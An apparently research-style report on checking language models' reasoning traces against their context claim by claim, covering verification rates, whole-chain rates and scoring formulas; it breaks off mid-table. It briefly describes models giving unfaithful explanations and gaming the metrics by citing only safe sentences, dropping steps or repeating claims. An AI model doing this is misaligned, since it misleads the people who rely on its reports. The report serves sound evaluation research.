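# Checking a language model's step-by-step explanations against their source, claim by claim

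## What it means for an explanation to be grounded in its input

People often give a language model material to work from, such as a contract, a patient record, a photograph, or passages retrieved by a search system. This material is called the context. When asked a question, the model writes out its reasoning and then answers. The reasoning is grounded if the context supports what it asserts. To measure groundedness, researchers split the reasoning into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, and compare each claim with the context.

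An old medical text can serve as the example. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried out remedies for scurvy aboard HMS Salisbury. His own account, which the American Revolution Institute reprints as *Excerpt from James Lind's A Treatise on Scurvy* (2023), begins with twelve patients who had similar symptoms, lay in the same part of the ship and ate the same food. Two of them got a quart of cider a day, two others elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid), and so on through six treatments, by the count of the James Lind Library. The two men who ate oranges and lemons improved fastest. Suppose a model receives this account, along with the question of which remedy worked best, and writes:

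1. Lind treated twelve men who had scurvy.
2. He kept their diet the same and gave each pair a different remedy.
3. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest.
4. Oranges and lemons therefore worked best of the six remedies.

It then answers "oranges and lemons", which is right.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

A reader can learn little about those four steps from the right answer alone. Lind's trial is famous, so a model that saw the story often enough in training could give the same answer even if the results were removed from its context. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish this kind of recall from reasoning. One of their examples is a test question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Answering it requires having seen the term, because there is nothing to work it out from. Models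 also reach right answers through faulty steps. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, describe models that cite an irrelevant document or confuse two entities when answering questions over several documents, yet still arrive at the expected answer.

In some settings, models often reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 pieces of step-by-step reasoning from three small models. Depending on the model, between 50 and 69 percent of the correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the study's threshold for soundness. The problem was worst on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) present *GRACE*, a collection of model reasoning with human labels on every step. Of the cases with at least one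 step that the context did not support, 49.5 percent still reached the right answer. That figure should not be expected in ordinary use, because they selected cases on which automatic judges disagreed. The small models in the other study are also well behind the best current ones. Pham and colleagues also found cases where the context fully supported the reasoning but the answer was wrong.

Checking the steps as well as the answer is useful in practice. A lawyer who cannot tell at a glance whether an answer is right may still be able to check the steps, because each one points to something in a document. Nwadike and colleagues mention debugging, teaching and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), where one wrong step can spoil later work even if the answer happened to be correct. They also point out that outside researchers usually cannot inspect the internal computations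 of the leading models. Those researchers can still inspect the written steps.

### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

A *reasoning trace*, also known as a chain of thought, comes before the answer and can shape it, because the model computes each new piece of text from everything already written. But the model may have been going to give the same answer before it wrote the first step, in which case the trace changed nothing. An account that the model writes after its answer cannot have shaped that answer. *Explanation* is the general word for any text that a model gives as its reasons, before the answer or after it. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) divides the output of reasoning models into a trace, an optional further explanation and a final answer.

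*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses an extreme form of after-the-fact explanation, in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text to go with another model's decision. The text tends to be convincing because the component was trained to imitate human explanations, but nothing ties it to how the decision was made.

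Users may not see either kind in full. A provider may disclose the trace, a summary of it, or nothing, according to *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports. Checking a summary tests only the steps it includes, and the omitted steps could be better or worse.

### Five properties

A claim is *grounded* if the context supports it. For example, Lind's account supports the claim that he treated twelve men, but not that he treated twenty. A grounded claim does not have to repeat the source's wording. Pham and colleagues also accept claims that follow validly from the context, such as one that combines facts from two passages.

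*Truth about the world* does not depend on any document. For example, a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy regardless of what Lind or anyone else wrote about it.

A step is *valid* if it follows from the steps and facts before it. In the example, "Oranges and lemons therefore cure fevers too" would be an invalid fifth step, although everything before it is grounded. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), Lee and Hockenmaier report that some researchers require the earlier steps to entail the new one, meaning that it must be true if they are, while others require only that it not contradict them.

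*Informativeness* is how much a step adds towards the answer beyond what is already there. If the question is which remedy worked, "The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest" nearly answers it. "The Salisbury was at sea" is grounded and true but doesn't help answer it.

*Faithfulness* is how well the explanation matches the process that produced the answer. If the model answered from its memory of a famous story, and would have given the same answer without Lind's results in its input, a trace that derives the answer from those results is unfaithful, even though every line of it may be grounded, true and valid.

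A single mistake can violate more than one of these. Lee and Hockenmaier use the example of a step that gives 1965 as the year of Einstein's death. If the context gives the year as 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, it is invalid. The border between groundedness and validity can also blur. If the context gives only his birth year and age at death, a checker (the person or model that decides whether the context supports a claim) will pass the claim that he died in 1955 if deductions count as support, but not if the context must state the year directly. Two careful checkers can therefore score the same explanation differently.

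### True but unsupported, supported but false

A claim can be true but not grounded in its source, or grounded but false. Suppose the model adds a step saying that citrus fruit supplies the vitamin C that scurvy patients lack. This is correct, but a checker working from Lind's account has to mark it unsupported, because nobody in his century knew of vitamins. According to the article *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002), Lind thought of scurvy as a disease of faulty digestion, not of dietary deficiency. If a model reads his treatise and writes that faulty digestion causes scurvy, the claim is grounded but false.

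Researchers who study automatic summaries found early on that a statement can be true even when its source doesn't support it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to mark unsupported content in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. In one example they discuss, a system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never mentioned the year. The system got the candidate's name wrong in the same sentence. Journalists who write such summaries often add true background too.

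Studies differ on how often unsupported additions are true. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the material that came from outside the article was erroneous. A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) concentrated on names and other entities and reported in *Hallucinated but Factual!* that much unsupported content was factual. The proportion probably depends a good deal on the system and on what one counts. A claim that fails the check against the context may still be true, and finding out requires checking other sources.

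Whether such a claim should count against the model depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues were in favour of summaries that draw on outside knowledge, as long as the result is factual. Yu and colleagues treat a lack of support as a failure when the task requires an answer supported by a particular document. In an open search for facts, they do not treat a claim as false just because no source was found, and they use a third label, "unknown", for claims that cannot be decided from the available evidence. Groundedness therefore depends on the chosen context. Replacing Lind's treatise with a modern textbook would make the claim about vitamin C grounded and the claim about digestion ungrounded, without changing whether either claim is true.

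### Two meanings of "faithful"

Research on summaries and on retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches passages and a model answers from them, commonly uses "faithful" for what this report calls grounded. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, a set of automatic scores for such systems, call an answer faithful to its context if the claims in it "can be inferred from the context". Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how models arrive at their outputs, use the word differently. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process" that led the model to its prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, follows their definition and warns that a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss the computations that influenced the output.

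The same explanation can be faithful in one usage and unfaithful in the other. Suppose the model misreads Lind's account, concludes that the cider drinkers recovered fastest, writes this in its explanation and answers "cider". The explanation is unfaithful by the definition in Ragas, because Lind's account contradicts it, but faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, provided that the misreading actually led to the answer.

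Several authors have tried to separate the meanings of "faithfulness" by using longer names. Pham and colleagues write "context faithfulness" and "process faithfulness". Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, distinguish "input faithfulness" from "reasoning faithfulness" and remark that many researchers confuse them. Liu and colleagues use a hybrid score, for which a judge model checks whether the documents support the reasoning and whether the plan, citations, reasoning and answer agree with one another. Wang and colleagues also describe a study that called a case "faithful" only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

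The rest of this report uses *groundedness* to mean that the context supports an explanation, and *faithfulness* to mean only that an explanation matches the process that produced the answer, even when a cited paper uses a different word.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasons. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging how good it looks, since anyone who already understood how the model reached its prediction would not need an explanation. A checker who compares claims with a context is in much the same position, because the claims may agree perfectly with the context even when the answer came from somewhere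 else.

Such a check usually produces a verification rate, which is the number of claims that the context supports divided by the number checked. The rate measures groundedness, but people would also like to use it to judge a model's reasoning. A model could get a high rate by restating the passage, or by adding accurate quotations to an answer it remembered, so the rate by itself doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Experiments are needed to find out how often models do either.

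## How the verification rate is computed

Much of the work on claim-by-claim checking builds on FActScore, a measure for long texts written by language models. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and measured how much of each biography Wikipedia supported. They judged atomic claims, which they call atomic facts, rather than whole sentences, because a sentence often mixes supported and unsupported information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40 percent of them were mixed. A language model split each biography into atomic facts, and annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then labelled each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt.

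The score of one response is

f = supported facts ÷ all facts in the response

and a model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts that the model answers. Prompts that it declines to answer drop out. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent. These were the systems of early 2023, and their scores are no guide to current ones.

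Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, which lowers the score. In the published label counts, roughly one in six of the facts in PerplexityAI's answers was irrelevant, often because the system had copied search results about something else. Dropping those facts would have raised its score from 71.5 to about 85 percent.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia come close to meeting these conditions, but even there, about 70 percent of disagreements between two annotators arose because the fact was debatable. For example, one disagreement was over the statement that the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer, because he had produced only a single music video.

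### Replacing Wikipedia with the model's own input

Min and colleagues could often treat a claim's absence from Wikipedia as a sign of error, because an actor's page, for example, would normally list an important film. To test this, they searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for only three. Absence is weaker evidence of error when the source is the model's own input. A short passage about a clinic leaves out nearly everything about its staff, so a claim missing from the passage may well be true.

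A biography consists almost entirely of assertions, while a reasoning trace also contains plans, guesses, calculations and abandoned ideas. The trace's conclusions should also go beyond what the source states, so requiring explicit support for every sentence penalizes the conclusions of good inferences.

A made-up example shows what a researcher has to decide. The context is a short text about a nurse, who is no relation of the naval surgeon:

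> Mara Lind joined the Oslo clinic in 2015. She became head nurse in 2019. The clinic closed its night ward in 2021.

The question is how many years she had worked there when the ward closed. A model writes:

> Lind moved from Bergen to join the clinic in 2015. The clinic closed its night ward in 2021 because of budget cuts. 2021 minus 2015 is 6. So she had worked there for six years.

The answer is reasonable, but the context mentions neither Bergen nor budget cuts.

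### Choosing what to check

The procedure starts by separating checkable claims from everything else. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which sentences in a reasoning trace matter, sorts sentences into eight functions, including planning, recalling facts, calculating, expressing doubt or backtracking, and checking earlier steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) adopts these categories for a tool that helps people find errors in traces. The tool sends a sentence to the checker only if it contains an objectively checkable claim, which excludes sentences such as "Let us consider this approach". *VeryTrace* (2026) uses a simpler scheme, in which each step assumes a fact from the context, deduces, computes or concludes. This makes it easy to check "2021 minus 2015 is 6" with a calculator and the two dates against the context.

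Researchers differ on which sentences to count. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, study models that answer questions about video and audio. They keep only sentences that someone could confirm by watching or listening, and they discard statements of reasoning, such as a sentence that begins with "Therefore" and rejects one of the options. By this rule, the conclusion about six years would not count. Their best model for sorting sentences still makes mistakes, reaching 84.2 percent balanced accuracy on 580 sentences labeled by humans. Balanced accuracy gives checkable and uncheckable sentences equal weight.

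A claim that something is missing from the source can be checked when the source is short. Anyone can read the three sentences about Mara Lind and confirm that none of them gives the date she left. Such a claim can also be important. In a question about a contract, the claim that it has no termination clause may decide the answer. The judge prompt in *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of tests for judge models, excludes nearly all claims of absence, along with hedges and comments on other statements, on the grounds that absence is "not verifiable at claim granularity". This is sensible when the checker sees a long reference document in pieces, but it excludes useful claims when the context is short.

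Withdrawn claims cause a different problem. Suppose the trace had begun with "Lind joined in 2019. No, that was when she became head nurse." The context contradicts the first sentence, but the second sentence corrects it. Counting the first sentence would lower the score because of a correction that most readers would welcome. To leave it out, someone has to judge whether the claim was really withdrawn, which is difficult in long traces. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and several struggled to connect premises with conclusions when a trace corrected itself or branched. It seems best to score withdrawn claims separately, since they show how the model reached its answer but are not part of the final argument.

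The verification rate also needs a rule for repeated claims. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracts claims from traces in which models solve puzzles, and its instructions keep a repeated claim if it occurs in different sentences. This is reasonable for studying how a trace develops, but in a verification rate it means that a model can score higher by repeating a correct claim.

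### Splitting and rewriting the claims

The next step is to split each remaining sentence into atomic claims. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, who study agents that analyse data, tell a language model to produce minimal standalone claims, to keep the original meaning and not to add facts. The explanation about Mara Lind gives six claims if the sum and the conclusion count:

1. Lind moved from Bergen.
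2. Lind joined the clinic in 2015.
3. The clinic closed its night ward in 2021.
4. Budget cuts caused the closure.
5. 2021 minus 2015 is 6.
6. Lind had worked at the clinic for six years when it closed its night ward.

A finer split could separate the move from its purpose and make seven claims, which would change the score again.

The sixth claim shows why claims need *decontextualization*, which means rewriting them so that they can be understood without the sentences around them. The model wrote "So she had worked there for six years", and a checker who sees only that sentence cannot tell who "she" is, where "there" is, or when the six years ended. The end date comes from the question, not the explanation, so in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) the model that does the rewriting is given the question along with two sentences on either side of the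 target. It rewrites the sentence before splitting it, as do Wan and colleagues. When they left out the rewriting, the match between their best model's claims and claims written by people fell from 81.8 to 79.8 on a 100-point scale of word overlap.

Rewriting can also add errors to a claim. If the sixth claim became "Lind, who came from Bergen, had worked at the clinic for six years", it would fail because of the Bergen detail, which was invented elsewhere in the explanation. The rewriter should add only what the reader needs to identify the people, places and times.

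Splitting can also lose the links between steps. In *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026) ask the model to note which earlier steps each step depends on. A second model then breaks the steps into facts with a subject, a verb and an object, and carries the links over. In the nurse example, the record would show that the sixth claim depends on the two dates and the sum but not on Bergen or the budget cuts.

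### Comparing a claim with the context

The checker now decides whether the context supports each claim. The simplest verdict is yes or no. Min and colleagues use the label "Not-supported" both for facts that Wikipedia contradicts and for facts it does not mention. Jin and colleagues likewise count missing, contradictory and weak evidence as no support. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) instead uses separate labels for claims that the context entails, claims it contradicts, claims it does not contain, and claims that nobody can verify.

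Labelling unsupported claims as either contradicted by the context or missing from it doesn't change the rate, but it separates two different faults. Neither of the unsupported claims about Mara Lind conflicts with the context, so the model added background that may be true. If it had written that she joined in 2014, it would have misread its input. Of the 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI that Min and colleagues examined, 13 conflicted with a particular sentence in Wikipedia and seven were missing from a page that should have mentioned them. Most of the others were subjective statements or labelling mistakes.

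When the context is long, the judge may receive only part of it. Jin and colleagues rank pieces of evidence by shared numbers, shared words and exact matches with the claim, and pass only the highest-ranked pieces to the judge. A claim can then fail because the ranking left out the passage that supports it.

A checker that is itself a language model can also make the opposite error, passing a claim because it is familiar from training even though the context does not support it. This is a real risk for well-known material such as James Lind's trial. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* describes a test that helps catch this error. The checker twice estimates the probability that a claim is supported, once with the full context and once with the passages that the model cited blacked out. If the two estimates are nearly the same, the cited passages added little support for the claim. The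 method flags a step when the difference is too small to justify the confidence that the model expressed in that step.

Some studies combine the verdicts of several judges. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), in which models reason over conflicting documents, gives each judge a weight. A document counts as support for a claim only if the judges who name it hold at least half of the total weight. At least two judges must also name it, unless only one gave a valid verdict. If three judges with weights of 6, 3 and 2 all give valid verdicts, the judge with weight 6 and at least one of the others must name the document.

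### Four scores for one explanation

Each of the six claims has a verdict, but the verification rate also depends on what counts as support and which claims belong in the denominator. The table shows four defensible ways to score the explanation about Mara Lind. A dash means the claim does not count.

| Claim | Explicit support only | Only claims about the source | Inference allowed, arithmetic dropped | Only source claims the answer needs |
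|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind moved from Bergen | fail | fail | fail | – |
| Lind joined the clinic in 2015 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The clinic closed its night ward in 2021 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Budget cuts caused the closure | fail | fail | fail | – |
| 2021 minus 2015 is 6 | fail | – | – | – |
| Lind had worked there for six years | fail | – | pass | – |
| **Verification rate** | **2/6 (33%)** | **2/4 (50%)** | **3/5 (60%)** | **2/2 (100%)** |

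Demanding explicit support for everything gives 33 percent, and this is hard to defend for reasoning. It treats a correct sum and a sensible conclusion as if they were as bad as the invented budget cuts. Counting only claims about the source avoids this, but then the conclusion goes unchecked. *RankJudge* is close to the third column, since its prompt accepts reasonable inferences that combine several statements from the context. (Keeping the sum and passing it would give 4/6.)

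The perfect score in the last column is the most likely to mislead. It is a good measure of whether the facts behind the answer came from the context, but a reader who sees "100 percent" will not expect two invented details. Someone also has to decide which claims the answer needs, and a lenient decision can remove almost any unsupported claim from the count.

A model can also shrink the denominator by leaving sentences uncited. Wan and colleagues ask models to cite the part of the video or audio that supports each checkable sentence, but they can judge citation quality only for the sentences that have citations, so a model could score well by citing only its safest sentences. They therefore multiply citation quality by *coverage*, the share of checkable sentences that carry a citation. A model that cites half of its checkable sentences, all of them perfectly, gets 50 percent.

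The right column to use depends on the purpose. If a study reports separate counts for source facts, sums and inferences, readers can work out whichever rate they need, which they can't do from a percentage alone.

### What an inferred step may rest on

The context doesn't state the conclusion about six years, so the checker must work out whether it follows, using either the context alone or the context and the model's earlier steps.

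Adding earlier steps makes no logical difference as long as the context entails them. If the context entails the two dates, and the context and the dates together entail the conclusion, then the context alone entails the conclusion too. A perfect checker would therefore give the same verdict with or without the earlier steps. Real checkers often miss a conclusion that takes several steps to reach, but recognize it when given the steps in between. Including the earlier steps therefore matters in practice, especially if they contain mistakes.

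*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows both kinds of failure in a puzzle with abstract rules. A rule such as VD → H3 means that H3 can be derived from VD. The context supplies a starting symbol, D8, and a set of rules. The trace correctly derives H3 and then AZ. It then derives SG from AZ using a rule that does not exist, and C6 from SG using a real rule. A checker that used only the context rejected H3, although H3 follows from D8 through five rules. When the checker could use all the earlier steps, it accepted H3 but also accepted C6, which depends on the invented step. Only the method that used the context and the earlier steps that had passed judged all four steps correctly.

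That method, called ARES, also handles steps whose support is uncertain. If the checker gives an earlier step a probability of 0.8, ARES includes it among the premises in about 80 percent of repeated runs, then averages the verdicts on the later step. This repetition takes a lot of computation. For a chain of ten steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the theory requires 265 samples per step. In practice, reusing earlier verdicts reduced the number to between 3 and 31 percent of the theoretical figure.

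The benefit depends on how often mistakes carry over from one step to the next. On the rule puzzles, which You and colleagues designed to contain such mistakes, ARES scored 0.90 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives sound and unsound steps equal weight. The same checker scored 0.62 when it used the context alone and 0.49 when it used all earlier steps. On DeltaBench, a set of long model-written traces, ARES scored 0.71 and the checker that used all earlier steps scored 0.70. You and colleagues explain that natural traces contain fewer such errors and that annotators do not always mark them.

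For groundedness, it is better to check each step against the context plus the earlier supported steps. This gives the checker short steps to judge and prevents an unsupported claim from being used as evidence for the next one. *LogicTrack* (2026) applies the same principle while the model is still writing. It translates each step into formal logic, tests it with a solver, and adds the conclusion to the available premises only if the step passes.

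Jin and colleagues' Grounding Rate is looser in this respect because, for ordinary agents, the evidence includes the agent's own written thoughts as well as its code and the results of running it. A claim in the final answer could therefore pass because the agent had asserted it earlier. The rate measures whether a reader can find support for a claim in the record of the agent's work. This is useful for auditing, but such support is weaker than support from the original data.

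*Mistakes that carry over.* Suppose the model had misread the context and written that Lind joined in 2019, that 2021 minus 2019 is 2, and that she had therefore worked there for two years. Researchers disagree about how many mistakes this is. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024), annotators judged facts and logic separately, and assumed that every stated fact was right when judging the logic. In one example, a model gives a wrong population for Texas and concludes that Texas has more people than California, which is logically correct because it follows from the figures given. By the same standard, the two-year conclusion would pass on logic, and only the date would fail.

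*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to move towards an answer, but records it as a consequence of that error rather than a new kind of mistake. A step that only restates the current position without building on the error counts as correct. For a verification rate, failing the two-year conclusion seems right, because the context does not support it. Recording the cause as well prevents one misread date from looking like two misreadings.

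*Unstated assumptions.* Even the correct conclusion about six years depends on more than subtraction. The context never says that Lind still worked at the clinic in 2021, and without months, the time between the two events could be anywhere from just over five years to nearly seven. A checker that requires strict entailment could reject the claim, while one that accepts reasonable inferences would pass it. Showing the checker the question helps, because the question presupposes that she still worked there. *LogicTrack* has the model list each step's background assumptions separately from what it takes from the context, so that a judge can assess them. The list shows where checkers might disagree but does not resolve the disagreement.

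### Requiring every claim to pass

Some studies use a stricter measure, the *whole-chain rate*, which is the share of explanations in which every checked unit passes. Jacovi and colleagues call a chain of reasoning correct only if all its steps are correct, except those irrelevant to the question. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests answers about long documents, fails a response if any informative claim lacks support, but exempts claims that don't need support.

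The explanation about Mara Lind fails this test because it invents two details, Bergen and the budget cuts. It would pass only if the researcher had already removed both from the count, as in the last column of the table. Excusing irrelevant steps would not make it pass under the rules that Jacovi and colleagues use, because they judge whole sentences and each invented detail shares a sentence with a date that the answer needs.

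The whole-chain test is harder to pass the longer an explanation is. If the context supports each claim with probability p, and the claims are independent, then all n claims pass with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, the result is

- 77 percent for 5 claims,
- 60 percent for 10 claims,
- 36 percent for 20 claims,
- 8 percent for 50 claims.

To pass half the time, an explanation with 20 claims needs a probability of about 0.966 for each one.

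The whole-chain rate, which requires every claim in an explanation to pass, can distort comparisons between models because they differ greatly in how much they write. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected, GPT-4 averaged 61 facts and the smaller model Alpaca about 17. If both had been right about 95 percent of their facts, about 42 percent of Alpaca's biographies would have passed, compared with about 4 percent of GPT-4's. A model could also raise its whole-chain rate by leaving out steps, which would make its reasoning harder to check.

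The test is still useful because a longer explanation has more chances to contain a mistake, and in a proof or a drug calculation one mistake may be enough to ruin the result. The whole-chain rate measures how likely an explanation is to be free of unsupported claims. It is a poor guide to the model's per-claim accuracy unless the explanations are about equally long.

Treating errors as independent is also a simplification, since one mistake often leads to others. At a verification rate of 95 percent, 100 explanations with 20 claims each contain 100 unsupported claims. If every explanation contains one of them, the whole-chain rate is zero. If five explanations contain all 100, the whole-chain rate is 95 percent, and a reader can trust every claim in the other 95 explanations but none in those five.

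### Averaging over claims or over explanations

A study of many explanations has to combine their results into one number. One way is to calculate a rate for each explanation and take the average, as FActScore does. If explanation k has nₖ claims and the context supports sₖ of them, the average over m explanations is

(s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂ + … + sₘ/nₘ) ÷ m

Jin and colleagues pool all the claims instead:

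(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Averaging over explanations and pooling their claims can give very different rates. Suppose a study contains only the explanation about Mara Lind, where the context supports 2 of 6 claims, and a longer one, where it supports 27 of 30. The average over explanations is 62 percent. Pooling gives 29/36, or 81 percent, because most of the claims come from the longer explanation.

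Pooling claims is suited to measuring how often a statement by this model has support, while averaging over explanations is suited to measuring what a user can expect from a typical answer. *From Evidence to Judgment* averages over examples so that a long response does not gain weight by producing more claims, and it extracts at most eight claims from any response. Min and colleagues found that errors were more common towards the end of a biography, so a limit that kept only the first claims would make a model look better than it is.

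Explanations with no checkable claims need a rule too. They add nothing to either sum when the claims are pooled. In an average over explanations, each has a rate of 0/0, so the researcher must leave them out or assign them a value. In a whole-chain test they pass, because they contain nothing that could fail. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* deals with a similar problem by disqualifying responses that do not properly address the user's request, however well the document supports them.

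All these rates count only what the model wrote. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely correct but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend publishing the average number of facts and the share of refusals next to the score. Jin and colleagues report task scores next to their Grounding Rate. In one of their experiments, a version of their model trained on single operations but not on complete analyses had a higher Grounding Rate than the full version (95 percent compared with 88 percent), but its overall task score was only about half as high.

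## Formal accounts of informativeness and faithfulness

Researchers have also written formulas for informativeness and faithfulness, which the verification rate does not measure. The formulas make it easier to see what each criterion depends on. Early formulas defined informativeness very similarly to groundedness.

### Scores built on similarity to the source

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 scores for step-by-step reasoning, most of which need no human-written solution for comparison. Many of the scores use an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine between two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. For a step hᵢ and a source s made up of sentences sⱼ, the alignment of the step is

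r-align(hᵢ → s) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] ÷ 2

so each step gets credit for the one source sentence it most resembles. With N steps and T source sentences, the two scores that matter here are

Faithfulness-Step = (1/N) Σᵢ r-align(hᵢ → s)

Informativeness-Step = ½ × [(1/T) Σₜ r-align(sₜ → h) + (1/N) Σᵢ r-align(hᵢ → s)]

Faithfulness-Step measures groundedness, despite its name. Informativeness-Step averages that score with one computed in the opposite direction, which measures how well the steps cover the source.

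In the example about the nurse Mara Lind, a two-step explanation might mention only when she joined and when the night ward closed. If the best cosines for the steps are 0.8 and 0.6, their alignments are 0.9 and 0.8, and Faithfulness-Step is 0.85. If the best cosines for the source sentences are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, their alignments average 0.77, and Informativeness-Step is 0.81. Leaving out her promotion to head nurse lowers Informativeness-Step, although the promotion has no bearing on how long she had worked there. An explanation that copied the whole source would get the maximum of 1 on both scores. A step with a best cosine of zero still gets an alignment of 0.5, so neither score measures the share of claims that the source supports.

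Golovneva and colleagues distinguished nine types of error, including facts that do not match the source, repetition, and information that may be right but that the answer does not need. They tested the scores with Somers' D, a rank correlation from −1 to 1. On six datasets with artificially inserted errors, the best of the alignment scores reached between 0.76 and 1.00. On five datasets with human judgements of real model output, the range was 0.34 to 0.58, even though they reported the highest correlation over all error types. They also found that no fixed threshold worked across datasets. A cut-off of about 0.95 that picked out repetition in one dataset would have flagged nearly every explanation in another, including the good ones.

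### Premises and conclusions

*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) treats an explanation as an informal proof and scores its correctness and informativeness separately. It first splits each step into smaller units, using a program that finds who did what to whom in a sentence. It then labels each unit as a premise or the conclusion, based on the unit's position and on words such as "so" and "because". For example, "Lind joined in 2015 and the ward closed in 2021, so she had worked there for six years" has two premises and one conclusion.

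Correctness has two parts. Within a step, a model trained to recognize entailment estimates the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. Across steps, the score is

1 − maxᵣ P(r contradicts the conclusion)

where r ranges over the sentences of the context and the conclusions of earlier steps. An explanation gets the score of its worst step.

Entailment is better than similarity at catching bad inferences. In one example, the context contains the fact that Earth is a kind of planet, and the explanation concludes that the Moon orbits Earth. When Prasad and colleagues changed the premise to "earth is not a planet", a ROSCOE similarity score fell from 0.86 to 0.24, because the sentence no longer matched the source. When they instead changed the conclusion to its opposite, the similarity score fell only to 0.67. The within-step entailment score fell from 0.91 to 0.21 with the changed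 premise and to 0.25 with the changed conclusion.

But these formulas do not require the context to support the premises. Suppose a model writes "Budget cuts hit the clinic in 2021, so the clinic had less money that year." The premise entails the conclusion and nothing in the context contradicts it, so the step could pass both tests even if the premise is invented. On explanations with inserted errors, the test for contradictions had a correlation of 0.90 with negated statements but only 0.14 with hallucinated ones, which usually contradict nothing. The within-step test did much better on hallucinations (0.71), since a made-up conclusion rarely follows from its premises. ReCEval's correctness is therefore closer to validity than to groundedness, and a verification rate would catch some invented claims that it misses.

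### Information that a limited reader can use

To score informativeness, Prasad and colleagues measure how much easier a step makes it to predict the answer. They take the mathematics from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, who start from a set V of predictors, for example everything that one type of language model can learn to compute. A predictor f reads some input x and assigns a probability to each possible outcome y. The uncertainty about Y that remains after reading X is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve:

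H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

The V-information from X to Y is the reduction in that uncertainty compared with reading nothing (∅):

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. With a smaller V, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, it carries as much information as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decode it, and no processing can increase mutual information. But a reader with limited computing power learns almost nothing until someone decrypts the message, so computation can create usable information.

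A good deduction in an explanation adds no information in Shannon's sense. The sentences about Mara Lind already determine that 2021 minus 2015 is 6. A step that does the subtraction can still help a reader or a small model, so it can be both fully grounded and informative. How informative it is depends on the reader, and it helps a predictor less if the predictor would have done the subtraction anyway.

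V-information is an average over a dataset. To score single cases, researchers use *pointwise V-information*, which *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) introduced:

PVI(x → y) = −log g′[∅](y) + log g[x](y)

g is the best predictor given x, and g′ is the best predictor given no input. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Suppose that g′ assigns the answer "six years" a probability of 1/16, which is 4 bits of surprise, and that g assigns it 1/2 given an explanation, which is 1 bit. The explanation is worth 3 bits. If it had instead lowered the probability to 1/32, it would be worth −1 bit. A misleading explanation can therefore have negative value, although the average over a whole dataset cannot be negative.

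ReCEval applies this one step at a time. The gain from step i is

log P(answer | steps up to i) − log P(answer | steps before i)

With made-up probabilities, an explanation about Mara Lind might develop like this:

| Step added | Probability of "six years" afterwards | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
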